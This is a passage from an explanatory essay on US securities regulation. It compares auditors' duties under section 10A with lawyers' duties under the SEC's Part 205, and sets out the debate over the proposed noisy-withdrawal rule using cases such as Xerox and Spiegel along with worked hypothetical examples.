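It can be harder to tell when an accounting dispute becomes an illegal act. The SEC alleged that Xerox overstated its equipment revenue by at least $3 billion between 1997 and 2000, while local staff at its auditor, KPMG, repeatedly warned KPMG's headquarters. KPMG told Xerox's finance chief and audit committee chair that some practices were wrong, but the SEC faulted KPMG for not taking the matter to the board and the full audit committee until an SEC investigation had begun.

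DiBianco and Lawrence object that during an audit, an auditor may see only a disagreement over accounting standards, and that the SEC's approach would make the auditor judge whether the managers were acting in good faith. This objection is weaker if the SEC is right that an act can be illegal without intent. But then almost any material error in a company's books is an illegal act, and the company avoids a section 10A report mainly by correcting the error.

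### One business day each, and what resignation excuses

A company whose board receives a section 10A report has one business day to notify the SEC and must give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor does not receive the copy by the end of that day, it must either resign or send its report to the SEC within one more business day. An auditor that reported to the board orally sends the SEC its written record of that report.

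If the company fails to notify the SEC and the auditor resigns, section 10A(b)(4) still requires the auditor to send the SEC its report no later than one business day after the company's failure. The SEC wrote in 1996 that resignation "does not negate" the obligation, and GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit agency, also states that section 10A still applies if the auditor resigns. Some summaries omit this requirement. DiBianco and Lawrence, for instance, write that the auditor "must either resign from the engagement or furnish" the report, which makes it sound as if a firm could resign without reporting.

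A firm that resigns earlier still owes the board a report if it has already concluded that the three conditions hold, because the statute does not excuse it for having resigned. But if it leaves before reaching those conclusions, while the facts are still unclear, then on the statute's wording it has nothing to report formally. Dismissing the auditors can have the same effect. The auditors of Chancellor Corporation, which leased transport equipment, told its board and audit committee that the company had included a subsidiary's results too early. According to the SEC, the chief executive and finance chief then fabricated a document to support their version. The auditors did not change their view, and Chancellor dismissed them in February 1999. The dismissed auditors told their successors that they doubted the document was genuine, but the successors never checked it with the subsidiary's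 shareholders.

Other rules partly fill this gap. A company must publicly announce its auditor's departure on Form 8-K. It must also disclose recent disagreements with the auditor about the accounts, and whether the auditor had warned that it could no longer rely on what managers told it. The GAO found that SEC staff searched these filings, and letters announcing the end of audit engagements, for cases where someone should have filed a section 10A report.

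### Who receives the report at the SEC

The SEC (1997) adopted Rule 10A-1, which requires notices and reports to go to its Office of the Chief Accountant. The company's notice must identify the company and the auditor, give the date the company received the auditor's report, and include either a copy of the report or a summary of the likely illegal act and its possible effect on the accounts. The company may add its own view.

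This arrangement lets the company present its side first. In 1996 the SEC already had a similar rule for brokerage firms, but that rule required an auditor to tell the SEC if it disagreed with the firm's notice. Section 10A doesn't require this, so if a company sends a one-sided summary on time and gives the auditor a copy, the auditor has no duty under the section to send its own report.

Notices and reports are not public. Under the current Rule 10A-1, the SEC treats them as investigative records, exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act for as long as its other investigative records are. The SEC told Congress in 1993 that early publicity could interfere with an investigation, prejudice a fair trial or expose a confidential source. The Chief Accountant's office forwards each report to the SEC's enforcement division and to the staff who review company filings.

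Investors may still learn of the problem, because neither the company nor the auditor can use the rule to avoid any other disclosure they must make. In its 1996 proposal, the SEC predicted that public filings would improve, since companies and auditors were unlikely to publish anything that contradicted what they had told the agency in confidence. It also expected the threat of a report to give auditors "additional leverage" over managers, and thought auditors would rarely have to file one.

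### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

The SEC can impose a civil penalty on an audit firm that wilfully fails to send it a required report, and on anyone else who caused the failure. This penalty does not cover the earlier steps, such as informing the audit committee. But section 10A leaves the SEC's other powers unchanged, and the SEC has used them against auditors who failed to take those steps. PKF gave up $309,048 in fees and paid a $2 million penalty in the AremisSoft case, without admitting the allegations. KPMG paid $22.475 million in the Xerox case, including the return of its audit fees. The SEC also barred the Anicom partner from practising before it for three years.

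Private parties cannot hold an auditor liable for any "finding, conclusion, or statement" in a report it sends to the SEC under section 10A. For example, if the report wrongly links a chief executive to bribery, the executive cannot recover damages from the firm for that statement. The clause does not protect the firm against investors who sue because it failed to report or audited poorly. An auditor worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to report once the three conditions hold.

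The protection covers what the auditor sends to the SEC, and Rule 10A-1 extends it to an auditor's report that the company attaches to its own notice. If the company sends only a summary, neither section 10A nor the rule clearly covers the report the auditor gave the board.

Individual auditors have little ability to report to the SEC on their own initiative. According to Mondaq, they cannot qualify as SEC whistleblowers with information from a required audit if the tip would be "contrary to Section 10A".

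### A company that hides bribes

Suppose Tarrant Water, a listed company that builds water-treatment plants, paid $6 million to a consultant, who passed most of it to foreign officials. Tarrant won a $90 million contract and recorded the $6 million as marketing costs. Its auditor is now examining its 2025 accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Position under section 10A |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 3 February | An auditor finds the consultant's invoices but no sign of any work | The firm must assess whether an illegal act is likely |
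| Thursday 5 February | The firm tells the general counsel and the audit committee, which hires outside lawyers | The firm has passed on its suspicion promptly; no fixed deadline applies yet |
| Tuesday 3 March | Tarrant announces that its annual report will be late | Nobody has to tell the SEC about the suspected bribes |
| Wednesday 11 March | The lawyers find that the money probably reached two officials | The firm concludes that an illegal act is likely, weighs the possible fines and the risk to the contract, and updates the committee |
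| Wednesday 18 March | The chief executive refuses to correct the books or disclose the payments, and the board supports him | The firm concludes that all three conditions hold |
| Friday 20 March | The firm delivers its section 10A report to the board | Tarrant has one business day to notify the SEC |
| Monday 23 March | The day ends and the firm has received no copy of a notice | Tarrant has missed its deadline |
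| Tuesday 24 March | The firm sends its report to the Chief Accountant | This is its last day to do so, whether or not it resigns |

The SEC learns of the bribes seven weeks after the auditor first suspected them. Only the last two business days of that period have fixed deadlines, so a slower investigation could have delayed the news by months.

If the chief executive had instead stopped the payments, dismissed those responsible and corrected the accounts to the firm's satisfaction, the firm would not have owed a section 10A report. If Tarrant had notified the SEC on 23 March and sent the firm a copy, the firm would not have had to send its own report. If the firm had resigned on 10 March, before the lawyers finished, it probably would not have owed a section 10A report. Investors would then have learned from Form 8-K that the firm had left, but not necessarily why.

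### The auditors' duty and the lawyers' duty compared

Section 10A requires an auditor to respond to possible violations of any law, while Part 205 covers a narrower range of wrongdoing. But a lawyer's duty to go to the board, unlike an auditor's, does not depend on whether the violation will change the audit opinion. Part 205 also bars private lawsuits over a lawyer's failure to comply, while section 10A protects an auditor from such lawsuits only for what it reports, not for failing to report.

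| | Lawyers: Part 205 | Auditors: section 10A |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible evidence that makes a material violation reasonably likely | Information that any illegal act may have occurred; a formal report only if the three conditions hold |
| Recipient | Chief legal officer, then audit committee or board; telling the SEC is optional | Management and audit committee, then full board; the SEC must then hear from the company or the auditor |
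| Deadline | "Forthwith" to the chief legal officer; to the board if no appropriate response comes within a reasonable time | "As soon as practicable" up to the board; then one business day for the company and one more for the auditor |
| Secrecy | The report stays inside the company unless the lawyer uses the permission to tell the SEC | The SEC keeps notices and reports non-public, as it does its investigative records |
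| Protection | No private lawsuits over compliance or non-compliance; a shield against inconsistent state discipline for good-faith compliance | No private liability for statements in a report to the SEC |
| Penalty | Civil penalties, censure or a bar from practice before the SEC | Civil penalties for wilfully failing to send the SEC a required report; the SEC's general powers, including bars, for other breaches |

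## The case for making lawyers alert the regulator

Under Part 205, Reyes's duty ends with the board. The SEC's draft of November 2002 would also have required some lawyers whose boards had ignored them to make what lawyers call a noisy withdrawal, which meant warning the SEC that something was wrong without saying what.

### The proposal of November 2002

Suppose that Marsh, a partner at the scanner company's outside law firm, also worked on the quarterly report and also took the distributors' letters to the audit committee, without result. Under the SEC's draft, his duty to go outside the company would have arisen if he reasonably believed that a material violation was continuing or about to occur, and that it was likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or to investors. He would then have had to:

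- resign at once from all work for the company, giving "professional considerations" as the reason;
- tell the SEC in writing, within one business day of resigning, that he had resigned for professional considerations;
- promptly disown any part of an SEC filing that he had helped to prepare and reasonably believed was, or might be, materially false or misleading.

As an employee, Reyes could have kept her job, because the SEC thought that making her resign would be "unreasonably harsh". Within one business day she would have had to notify the SEC in writing that she intended to disown part of a filing, and then promptly disown it. If she had not worked on any tainted filing, she would have had nothing to disown and so no duty to contact the SEC.

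Neither lawyer would have had to mention the letters, and the SEC maintained that such a notice did not breach privilege. But a notice disowning the revenue figures in a particular quarterly report would have shown investigators where to start.

If the violation was over, both lawyers would have been allowed, but not required, to take the same steps. Few false filings would have counted as past violations, because the SEC treated a violation as continuing while a false statement stood uncorrected and investors might still rely on it. The scanner company's inflated profit would therefore have remained a continuing violation well after the filing date.

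A company might have tried to avoid the duty by dismissing the lawyer before it arose. The SEC had in mind a recent case in which a Florida lawyer told his company's top executives that it had inflated its profits by several million dollars, and the company fired him. In August 2002 the governors of the Florida Bar voted 22 to 15 that he could not take his concerns to the SEC. The draft would have allowed a lawyer in his position to notify the SEC and disown filings, but would not have required it, so a quick dismissal could still have made notification optional.

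Lawyers who reported to a qualified legal compliance committee would not have had to notify the SEC. If the company then refused the committee's remedy, each committee member, the chief legal officer and the chief executive would individually have had to notify the SEC.

### The alternative of January 2003

More commenters opposed noisy withdrawal than supported it, and the great majority asked for more time. On 23 January 2003 the SEC (2003) announced that it had adopted the duty to report up and extended the comment period on noisy withdrawal by 60 days. It also proposed an alternative in which the company, not the lawyer, would disclose the withdrawal. The SEC hoped this would answer objections about privilege and objections from foreign lawyers whose own laws forbade them to report a client.

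| | November 2002 proposal | January 2003 alternative |
|---|---|---|
| What the lawyer must conclude | Reasonable belief that a harmful violation is continuing or about to occur | Reasonable conclusion that there is "substantial evidence" of such a violation |
| Outside lawyer | Resigns, notifies the SEC and disowns tainted filings | Resigns and gives the company written notice |
| In-house lawyer | Notifies the SEC and disowns tainted filings | Stops work on the matter and gives the company written notice |
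| Who tells outsiders | The lawyer tells the SEC | The company tells the public within two business days; if it does not, the lawyer may tell the SEC |
| Violation that is over | Lawyer may take the same steps | No provision |
| Lawyer dismissed for reporting | May notify the SEC | Must notify the chief legal officer; the company must then disclose it |

The alternative was the tougher of the two in one respect, because investors would have learned of the dispute at the same time as the SEC. The company would have had to publish the lawyer's notice and "the circumstances related thereto", on Form 8-K if it was American. But the SEC also asked whether a company should be able to stay silent if its independent directors, advised by an uninvolved lawyer, decided that the departing lawyer had acted unreasonably or that the company had since fixed the problem.

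Some supporters of noisy withdrawal distrusted this alternative. Eliot Cohen, an investor in Hong Kong, told the SEC it was "unfathomable" that companies that refused to clean up wrongdoing would disclose it promptly and factually. The only safeguard against this was that the lawyer was allowed to tell the SEC. Cramton and colleagues would accept either version if the company had to describe the circumstances and the lawyer had to disown false filings.

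Comments closed on 7 April 2003, and the SEC has adopted neither version. Lee confirmed in 2022 that the duty to report up was still the only standard the SEC had issued under section 307. Part 205, including the permission to disclose in section 205.3(d), has not changed since 2003.

### When the board is the problem

A duty to report only as far as the board depends on the board acting. Koniak, Cramton and Cohen (2002), three law professors who wrote to the SEC in support of its draft, argued that managers withhold information from some boards and that other boards are reluctant to oppose managers. Painter (2002), who had organised the professors' letter to Harvey Pitt earlier that year, added that companies that have just sold shares to the public often have few independent directors, and that even independent directors sometimes refuse to act.

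Spiegel, an American retailer, became the supporters' main example. In February 2002 its auditor, KPMG, said the annual report would have to warn of substantial doubt about whether the company could stay in business. Spiegel's outside law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, advised that failing to file the report was illegal and could lead to civil penalties and even criminal prosecution. A three-man committee that could act for the board met in Hamburg on 31 May and rejected the advice. Its members were Michael Otto, who owned 90 per cent of the shares and held all the votes, and two of his business associates.

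According to Cramton and colleagues, the court-appointed examiner Stephen Crimmins found that Kirkland kept preparing notices that gave other reasons for the missing reports. Investors did not learn of KPMG's warning until March 2003, when the SEC sued Spiegel. Crimmins concluded that reporting up "was not enough" and that a noisy-withdrawal rule would have alerted the SEC sooner. Kirkland replied that the notices were not disclosure documents, and one of its partners said that no rule requires a lawyer to resign because a client rejects advice.

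Kirkland had done what Part 205 would later require, so the case is good evidence that reporting up can fail completely. It is weaker evidence that lawyers would have obeyed a further duty. Cramton and colleagues argue that state rules at the time required the firm to withdraw once Spiegel was using its work for an unlawful purpose. If they are right, the firm did not follow a duty it already had.

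Supporters also thought that a quiet resignation would achieve little. According to Koniak and colleagues, a company can continue its fraud after one lawyer resigns until the next one does, "and then the game begins again". Both SEC proposals would therefore have required the chief legal officer to tell any replacement why the previous lawyer had left, though the 2002 version would have limited the explanation to "professional considerations".

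### What the threat of a notice would change

In its January release, the SEC estimated that it would receive about ten notices a year. This was a guess for a paperwork calculation, and the SEC asked lawyers in the same release how often boards ignored them. Supporters thought the rule would be valuable even if lawyers sent few notices. The SEC had argued in November that even a limited disclosure would be such a "powerful incentive" to fix a violation that lawyers would seldom have to make one. Directors would know that a notice would almost certainly start an inquiry.

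Some invented figures show how this might work. The scanner company's chief executive controls its board. Correcting the quarterly report would cost him $2 million in lost bonus and share value. If he conceals the letters and the SEC finds out, he will lose $10 million. The SEC has a 10 per cent chance of finding out on its own and an 80 per cent chance if a lawyer sends a notice. He chooses whichever course has the lower expected cost.

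Correcting the report would cost him $2 million. If he is sure that his lawyers will stay silent, concealment has an expected cost of 10 per cent of $10 million, or $1 million, so he conceals. If he is sure that they will send a notice, the expected cost is 80 per cent of $10 million, or $8 million, so he corrects the report and the lawyers never have to send the notice. If he is unsure, his decision depends on the probability *q* that he gives to a notice. The chance of discovery is then 0.1(1 − *q*) + 0.8*q*, so concealment has an expected cost of $1 million plus $7 million times *q*. This exceeds the cost of correction once *q* is greater than one in seven, or about 14 per cent.

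| Chance of a notice, as he sees it | Chance that the SEC finds out | Expected cost of concealing | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | $1.0 million | Conceal |
| 5% | 13.5% | $1.35 million | Conceal |
| 50% | 45% | $4.5 million | Correct |
| 100% | 80% | $8.0 million | Correct |

On these figures a modest risk of a notice is enough, but Cramton and colleagues doubt that the existing permission to tell the SEC is sufficient, because they expect "few if any lawyers" to use it. They think a duty is more credible because it lets a lawyer tell the client "I have no choice". The client would also gain nothing by looking for a more pliable lawyer, since the next one would have the same duty.

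Lawyers who are permitted but not required to alert the regulator can still threaten to do so. In December 2003 a partner at the law firm Akin Gump wrote to the directors of TV Azteca, a Mexican broadcaster, that the firm was withdrawing because company officials would not disclose enough about a deal that could have earned the chairman $100 million. He reserved the right to inform the SEC. But directors who receive such a letter have more reason to hope the firm will stay silent than they would if it had a duty to report.

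The argument is weaker when correction would be ruinous. Suppose an honest report would bring down the scanner company and cost its chief executive $9 million. He would conceal the letters even if he were certain that a notice would follow, because concealment would cost him only an expected $8 million. Koniak and colleagues found it "difficult to imagine" a board choosing noise over compliance, but Spiegel's directors feared that suppliers would stop giving the company credit, and they withheld the report despite the warning of prosecution. In such cases a notice would not deter anyone, but the SEC would still learn of the problem months earlier.

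The chief executive might also avoid the correction by getting the directors' consent to a legal review that finds a colorable defence. If this cost him $200,000 and left the SEC with a 10 per cent chance of finding out, his expected cost would be $1.2 million, less than the cost of correction. Under the January alternative, this would still have counted as an appropriate response, so neither Reyes nor Marsh would have had to withdraw. The opponents' main objection is that he could keep the letters from his lawyers in the first place.

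The leverage argument is therefore strongest where correction is painful but bearable and the lawyer already has the evidence. It is hard to test by counting notices, because there would be few whether managers gave in to the threat or lawyers ignored the duty.

Painter saw a further use for the threat of noisy withdrawal as a "penalty default", a harsh rule that applies unless the parties arrange something better in advance. Companies could avoid it by setting up a qualified legal compliance committee. He expected many reports to go to these committees, so he wanted the SEC to make sure they were truly independent of managers. When the SEC dropped noisy withdrawal, it also removed one of the main reasons to create such a committee.

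### Auditors, patent lawyers and the purpose of privilege

Supporters could point out that auditors already had a duty to report out. The SEC based its draft partly on section 10A and used the same deadline of one business day. Marsh's notice would have revealed much less than an auditor's report, which has to describe the illegal act. The comparison is limited because auditors work for the public in a way that lawyers do not. But by then people commonly discussed the two professions together, as John Coffee did in a 2003 article on the attorney as gatekeeper.

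The consumer group Public Citizen (2003) found a closer precedent in the rules for patent lawyers. The Patent and Trademark Office already required them to reveal any fraud a client had committed on the office, even if state rules treated the information as confidential, and could bar those who did not from practicing before it. The office relies largely on the applicant's word when it grants a valuable monopoly, and Public Citizen argued that the SEC and investors depend on what companies tell them in much the same way.

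The group also thought the proposal "quite modest", because in most states it would only have required a step that lawyers could already take. The ABA's commentary on its confidentiality rule said a withdrawing lawyer could give notice of the withdrawal and disown earlier documents. In a 1992 opinion, the ABA's ethics committee said a lawyer might have to disown documents to avoid assisting a client's continuing fraud.

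According to Koniak and colleagues, the legal profession had once required more of lawyers than the SEC was proposing. The ABA's model code of 1969 told lawyers to disclose a fraud that a client had committed using their services and would not correct. The ABA added an exception for privileged information in 1974, after the SEC had tried to hold lawyers to a similar standard in the National Student Marketing case. It then interpreted "privileged" to cover nearly everything a lawyer learns from a client. More than 40 states had adopted the original rule, but only 14 accepted the change.

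These points help show that noisy withdrawal was not new to the profession. But if lawyers could already withdraw noisily, and sometimes had to, it is less clear that another rule would change what companies do. Public Citizen answered that requiring a step that state rules merely permit would substantially change how lawyers behave. Cramton and colleagues added that state authorities lack the resources and expertise to discipline large securities firms. Their case for the rule therefore depends heavily on the SEC being willing to enforce it.

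Some opponents doubted that the SEC had the power to require more than reporting up. Painter and Public Citizen argued that it did, because section 307 orders the SEC to issue "rules" setting "minimum standards", "including" a rule on reporting up. They read this as making reporting up one required item among several possible ones. The reading is strong, but it shows only that Congress allowed the SEC to require noisy withdrawal, not that Congress wanted it to.

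Supporters also answered the objection that the proposal threatened privilege. Lee called privilege "a means to an end which is fidelity to law and society". On this view, the law protects what clients tell their lawyers because good advice leads people to obey the law, and the protection serves no purpose when a client uses the lawyer to break the law. Courts already refuse to protect communications that further a crime or fraud. Cramton and colleagues stress that the privilege belongs to the company, not to its managers, and that new managers or a bankruptcy trustee can waive it.

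### Lee's wider standards

In 2022 Lee called on the SEC to return to section 307. She said that in some cases the agency knew who at a company was responsible for a misleading disclosure, but faced significant risks in charging that person because lawyers had been involved in the decision. She had seen executives protected in this way by legal advice she considered reckless.

Lee suggested several minimum standards for lawyers who advise on disclosure:

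- They should base their advice on the interests of the company and its shareholders, and consider what would happen to both if a decision not to disclose proved wrong.
- They should analyse independently and rigorously whether information is material.
- They should be competent in securities law, perhaps with compulsory continuing education.
- They should investigate warning signs before giving an opinion, and keep records that show why the advice was reasonable.
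- Their firms might need systems of quality control, as audit firms already do.

These standards would apply much earlier than a noisy withdrawal. Marsh could have had a duty to notify the SEC only after concluding that the company was breaking the law, and a lawyer who reasons towards the answer managers want may never reach that conclusion. But better advice would not have helped at Spiegel, where the directors heard sound advice and rejected it. Lee's standard on records would have restored some of the paperwork the SEC removed from its draft in 2003. The SEC has not added any of her standards to Part 205.

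## The case for keeping lawyers' reports inside the company

Lawyers split over noisy withdrawal largely by occupation. Kirby and Marino (2003) wrote in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act* that academics supported it, while lawyers who advised companies opposed it or had doubts. These practitioners did not object to reporting up. The American Bar Association (2002) told the SEC that lawyers sometimes have a clear duty to go to the board. A group of former SEC general counsels, writing for the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2002), strongly supported requiring lawyers to report up. Both groups wanted the SEC to go no further than that, at least for now.

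In April 2003, 79 law firms argued in a joint letter that reporting to the board should be enough. They reasoned that directors who overrule a lawyer without a second opinion risk being accused of knowingly allowing a violation. Prudent directors will therefore follow the advice or hire another lawyer, and if that lawyer finds no colorable defence, only a "foolhardy" committee would go ahead. The ABA added that new governance rules were putting more independent directors on boards. Spiegel's directors were foolhardy in this sense, but the firms claimed only that reporting up would work in virtually all cases. They argued that a rule designed for the exceptions would do more harm among the many companies that listen to their lawyers.

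### Managers who stop asking for advice

Suppose that before anyone signs the distributors' letters, the scanner company's finance chief asks Marsh whether the company can promise a right of return and still count the sales. Marsh says no, and the company drops the plan. No investor loses money, and no outsider hears about it. According to the official comment on the ABA's confidentiality rule, which the law firm McGuireWoods reproduces, lawyers know from experience that "almost all clients follow the advice given".

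If Marsh had a duty to alert the SEC, the finance chief would have to consider what might happen if he and Marsh disagreed. The 79 firms predicted that he might ask no lawyer, choose one with a less cautious reputation, or tell Marsh less. They expected this to happen early, before there was anything to report up, so the board could lose its warning too. A committee of the California bar, which Kirby and Marino quote, thought clients might find it "safer to avoid consulting counsel" on close questions, where they can need advice most. The 79 firms thought the SEC's alternative, in which the company would announce the lawyer's withdrawal, would discourage clients just as much.

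A small loss of candour could outweigh the benefits of a reporting duty, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 1,000 companies each have a plan that would break the law, and that they learn this only if they ask a lawyer. Those that don't ask go ahead. If all of them ask and 95 per cent follow the advice, lawyers prevent 950 violations. Now suppose that a duty to alert the SEC raises compliance to 99 per cent among companies that still ask, but 5 per cent of companies stop asking. Lawyers then advise 950 companies and prevent about 940 violations, about 10 fewer than without the duty.

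Suppose a share *p* of companies follow their lawyers' advice now, and a share *r* of those that still ask for advice under a reporting duty would follow it. The duty does harm if more than 1 − *p*/*r* of companies stop asking, because fewer companies then follow legal advice than before.

| Follow advice now | Follow advice under the duty | Share that must stop asking to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
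| 95% | 99% | 4% |
| 80% | 95% | 16% |
| 60% | 90% | 33% |

The bar's argument is therefore strongest if the bar is right that almost all clients already follow their lawyers' advice. But it also matters which companies stop asking for advice. If they are all companies that would have ignored it anyway, lawyers lose no chance to prevent misconduct, and the duty does no harm.

In *Attorney-Client Confidentiality* (2017), the law professor William Simon splits the bar's argument for confidentiality into two premises, that clients will not tell lawyers the facts without a promise of secrecy and that lawyers who know the facts lead clients to obey the law. He replies that a client who intends to obey the law anyway does not need the promise. Only a client who might go ahead with an illegal plan needs it, and it is not clear what a lawyer could say to stop that client. Explaining the penalties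 helps only if they are worse than the client expected. Secrecy also deprives the lawyer of the most powerful means of persuasion, the threat of disclosure.

Simon also doubts that lawyers can promise much secrecy under current rules. Securities law requires public companies to disclose a great deal, and a lawyer responsible for those disclosures must insist on them even if he learned the facts in confidence. The bar's rules also let lawyers reveal confidences to collect a fee. Simon mainly discusses individual clients, but he considers the case for strong confidentiality even weaker for organisations.

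His reply is strong when managers are contemplating fraud, but weaker when honest managers fear that the lawyer will be wrong. The 79 firms were worried about close questions, on which a company could reasonably disagree with a cautious lawyer and then face an SEC inquiry. A finance chief who intends to obey the law could have good reason to avoid that risk. The former general counsels at Cleary Gottlieb admitted that they did not know how many would do so. They thought the threat of a report might make clients either more likely to follow advice or less likely to seek it.

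### The evidence on candour

Simon wrote in 2017 that there was "virtually no information" on the overall effects of confidentiality, and that the bar had never shown interest in researching them. The best-known research on them is a survey that the law professor Fred Zacharias published in 1989. According to *Fred Zacharias's Skeptical Moralism*, he asked lawyers and clients in Tompkins County, New York, what lawyers told clients about confidentiality and its exceptions, and whether the exceptions made clients withhold information. The results suggested that lawyers were wrong to assume that clients would hold back if they understood the exceptions.

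This is useful evidence because Zacharias asked clients as well as lawyers, while the bar's comment letters relied on lawyers' beliefs about their clients. But people may not behave as they say they would. The finance chief of a listed company also has more to lose than most people who consult a lawyer in a small county, and has in-house lawyers who can explain the exceptions. Most importantly, a survey of clients leaves out anyone who decided not to consult a lawyer, which is one of the reactions the bar feared.

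Supporters of noisy withdrawal relied more on the experience of the states. Koniak and colleagues wrote in 2002 that four states, including Florida, New Jersey and Virginia, required lawyers to disclose a client's fraud in some circumstances, and that nobody was claiming this had destroyed the relationship between lawyers and clients. The ABA's 1969 rule had also required disclosure. It remained in force in most states until the late 1980s, and American companies kept hiring lawyers throughout that time.

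That is good evidence against the bar's more dramatic predictions. But nobody measured how much clients in those states told their lawyers, so a loss of 4 or 5 per cent, which could cancel the benefit, might easily have gone unnoticed. Clients may also have had little reason to fear the duty. Koniak and her colleagues themselves argued that states did not enforce their rules against securities lawyers. In Florida, for example, the bar's governors had voted that a dismissed lawyer could not go to the SEC. A manager who saw that vote would hardly have expected his lawyer to report him. Experience with duties that lawyers seldom perform cannot show how clients would respond to one that the SEC enforced.

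### Lawyers who report to protect themselves

A duty to alert the SEC might also change the advice that lawyers give. In its second letter, the American Bar Association (2003) warned that lawyers' wish to avoid lawsuits or discipline could conflict with managers' wish to run the business. It expected some lawyers to resign before the evidence was strong enough to require a notice, when the company most needed them. Others might send a notice on weak evidence because they feared punishment for staying silent.

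Suppose Marsh would lose $900,000 if he stayed silent about a real violation and $100,000 if he reported one that did not exist. If he considers only his own losses, he should report whenever the chance of a violation is above 10 per cent, which is $100,000 divided by the $1 million total. Protecting him from lawsuits over mistaken notices would lower that threshold further, even though the protection would seem fair.

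His losses could also push him toward silence. If any notice, right or wrong, would cost him another $1 million in fees from clients who no longer trusted him, he would lose less by staying silent even if he were certain of the violation. The 79 firms similarly wrote that if a firm had to resign from all its work for a company, the firm and the company would both be tempted to conclude that the violation was not material. It is therefore unclear whether the duty would have produced too many notices or too few. Before 2003 the usual complaint was that lawyers said too little, which makes many defensive notices seem unlikely, although early resignations remain plausible.

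Koniak and colleagues wanted lawyers to notify the SEC only when a prudent lawyer would conclude from the evidence that a violation was more likely than not. If there had to be a duty at all, the ABA wanted it to apply only when a lawyer actually knew of a violation. It much preferred the existing rule, which permits lawyers to tell the SEC but doesn't require it, because a lawyer who may choose when to speak can keep arguing with the board while the facts become clearer. That flexibility is useful in a close case, but it also lets a lawyer put off the decision indefinitely.

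### When the lawyer is wrong

Suppose Marsh resigns and the news gets out. The scanner company's shares fall from $50 to $40. A week later the head of sales finds letters, signed before the quarter ended, in which the distributors gave up their right to return the scanners. The profit was therefore correct, and the share price recovers. Shareholders who sold at $40 have still lost $10 a share, and the company must pay lawyers to answer the SEC's questions and perhaps to defend lawsuits.

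The ABA pointed out that more time with managers or outside experts might show that a lawyer was mistaken. A lawyer may also lack the expertise to judge whether a violation will cause "substantial injury", or whether the company's remedy is adequate. Once a matter has reached the right directors, the ABA argued, they should decide whether to disclose it. The ABA also thought the January 2003 alternative could do even more damage than the original proposal, because the company would have had to announce the withdrawal publicly. The 79 firms added that the company might have to make the announcement before it could put its case to the SEC, and that it could lose attorney-client privilege by describing the circumstances.

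If the lawyer is right, silence can also harm innocent investors, who buy at an inflated price and lose money once the truth comes out. The SEC's drafts gave companies several chances to correct a mistake before any notice. Marsh would already have explained his concerns inside the company, and the directors could have ended the matter by getting another lawyer's advice that the company had a colorable defence. The head of sales would probably have found his letters by then.

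Keeping the notice confidential would prevent most of the remaining harm. The ABA suggested that, if the SEC insisted on a notice, the company should at least be able to send it to the agency without publishing it. Section 10A already works this way for auditors, whose reports to the SEC are not public. An innocent company would still have to answer the SEC's questions, but its shareholders would be much less likely to sell in a panic. Confidentiality does not answer the candour objection, because managers would still fear what the SEC might do with the notice.

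### Who should govern lawyers

The bar objected to federal regulation partly on grounds of tradition. State supreme courts license lawyers and set their conduct rules, and the ABA regarded lawyers primarily as officers of the courts. The law firm Schiff Hardin & Waite asked the SEC to consult those courts before adopting noisy withdrawal. The Conference of Chief Justices opposed the proposal, although in August 2002 it had urged every state to let lawyers disclose frauds that clients committed using the lawyers' services. Cramton and colleagues suspected that the Conference had urged this partly to keep federal regulation to a minimum.

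The bar also made the more practical objection that the SEC is often the opponent of the lawyers it regulates, and that a lawyer defending a company may argue less forcefully if the SEC can end his right to practice before it. Badway, Horn and McGuinness (2019), in *Why Does the SEC Hate Lawyers*, argued that the SEC's cases against lawyers had since made this problem worse. They wanted the SEC to refer questions of professional conduct to state bars, and they wanted an independent board to review any charges the SEC planned to bring against lawyers.

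Koniak and her colleagues replied that federal bodies already regulated lawyers in other fields. The tax authorities had rules for tax lawyers, and bankruptcy judges applied conflict-of-interest rules that differed from those of nearly every state. Public Citizen also thought it proper for the federal government to regulate lawyers who appear before its agencies. Koniak and her colleagues argued that the alternative to SEC regulation was no effective regulation. None of the three knew of a state that had successfully disciplined a major law firm over its securities work.

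The three experts favoured federal rules and were reporting what they knew, not a systematic count. Even so, their point seriously weakens the case for leaving the discipline of securities lawyers to the states. Letting an agency discipline its opponents is still dangerous, but an independent review board could reduce that danger without returning the work to state offices that rarely do it.

### Washington State's challenge to the SEC

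In July 2003, the Washington State Bar considered whether its lawyers could use Part 205's permission to tell the SEC about a violation, given that state and federal rules conflicted. Part 205 let lawyers reveal confidences both to prevent a client from committing a crime and to repair the harm from a past fraud, but Washington's rules then allowed only the first.

In its interim opinion, the bar reasoned that Part 205 permitted lawyers to tell the SEC but did not require it, so they could obey both sets of rules by staying silent. The bar therefore concluded that its own prohibition still applied. It also warned that a lawyer who ignored the opinion could not fairly claim to have complied "in good faith" with Part 205, and so would lose the federal protection against state discipline.

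Prezioso, the SEC's general counsel, had already told the bar that a state could not forbid what the federal rule permitted. A committee of the California bar then replied to the SEC, in what Cramton and colleagues count as the third round of the dispute. California had particular reason to care because, according to William Simon, its rules often require lawyers to stay silent about a client's fraud, even if they unintentionally assisted it.

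The SEC had a strong precedent in *Fidelity Federal v. de la Cuesta* (1982). The Supreme Court held there that a federal regulation overrode California's limits on a certain mortgage clause, even though the regulation only permitted savings banks to use the clause. The SEC's position was weaker on its authority to grant the permission, because section 307 specifies only a duty to report up. Only a court could settle the question, not the bar's opinion or Prezioso's letter.

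The conflict extended well beyond Washington. In *Proposed SEC Standards*, Roy Simon (2003) explained that New York's code let lawyers reveal a client's intention to commit a crime, but not information that would repair the consequences of past wrongs. Kirby and Marino thought that no state's rules would let lawyers disclose a violation short of fraud, such as some breaches of fiduciary duty.

If Reyes had practised in Washington in 2003 and discovered the letters after the company had filed its report, she might have had the SEC's permission to reveal them while her own bar forbade it. She could have stayed silent without breaking either set of rules, but she might have lost her licence for speaking. The bar's reasoning therefore made the federal permission much less useful. It also gave supporters of noisy withdrawal an argument that the bar is unlikely to have intended. A lawyer cannot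 obey both a federal duty to disclose and a state rule against it, and a valid federal rule prevails in such a conflict, so a duty would have protected Reyes better than the permission did. Washington has since narrowed the conflict by adopting the ABA provision that lets a company's lawyer report outside the company in some cases.

### What would settle the candour question

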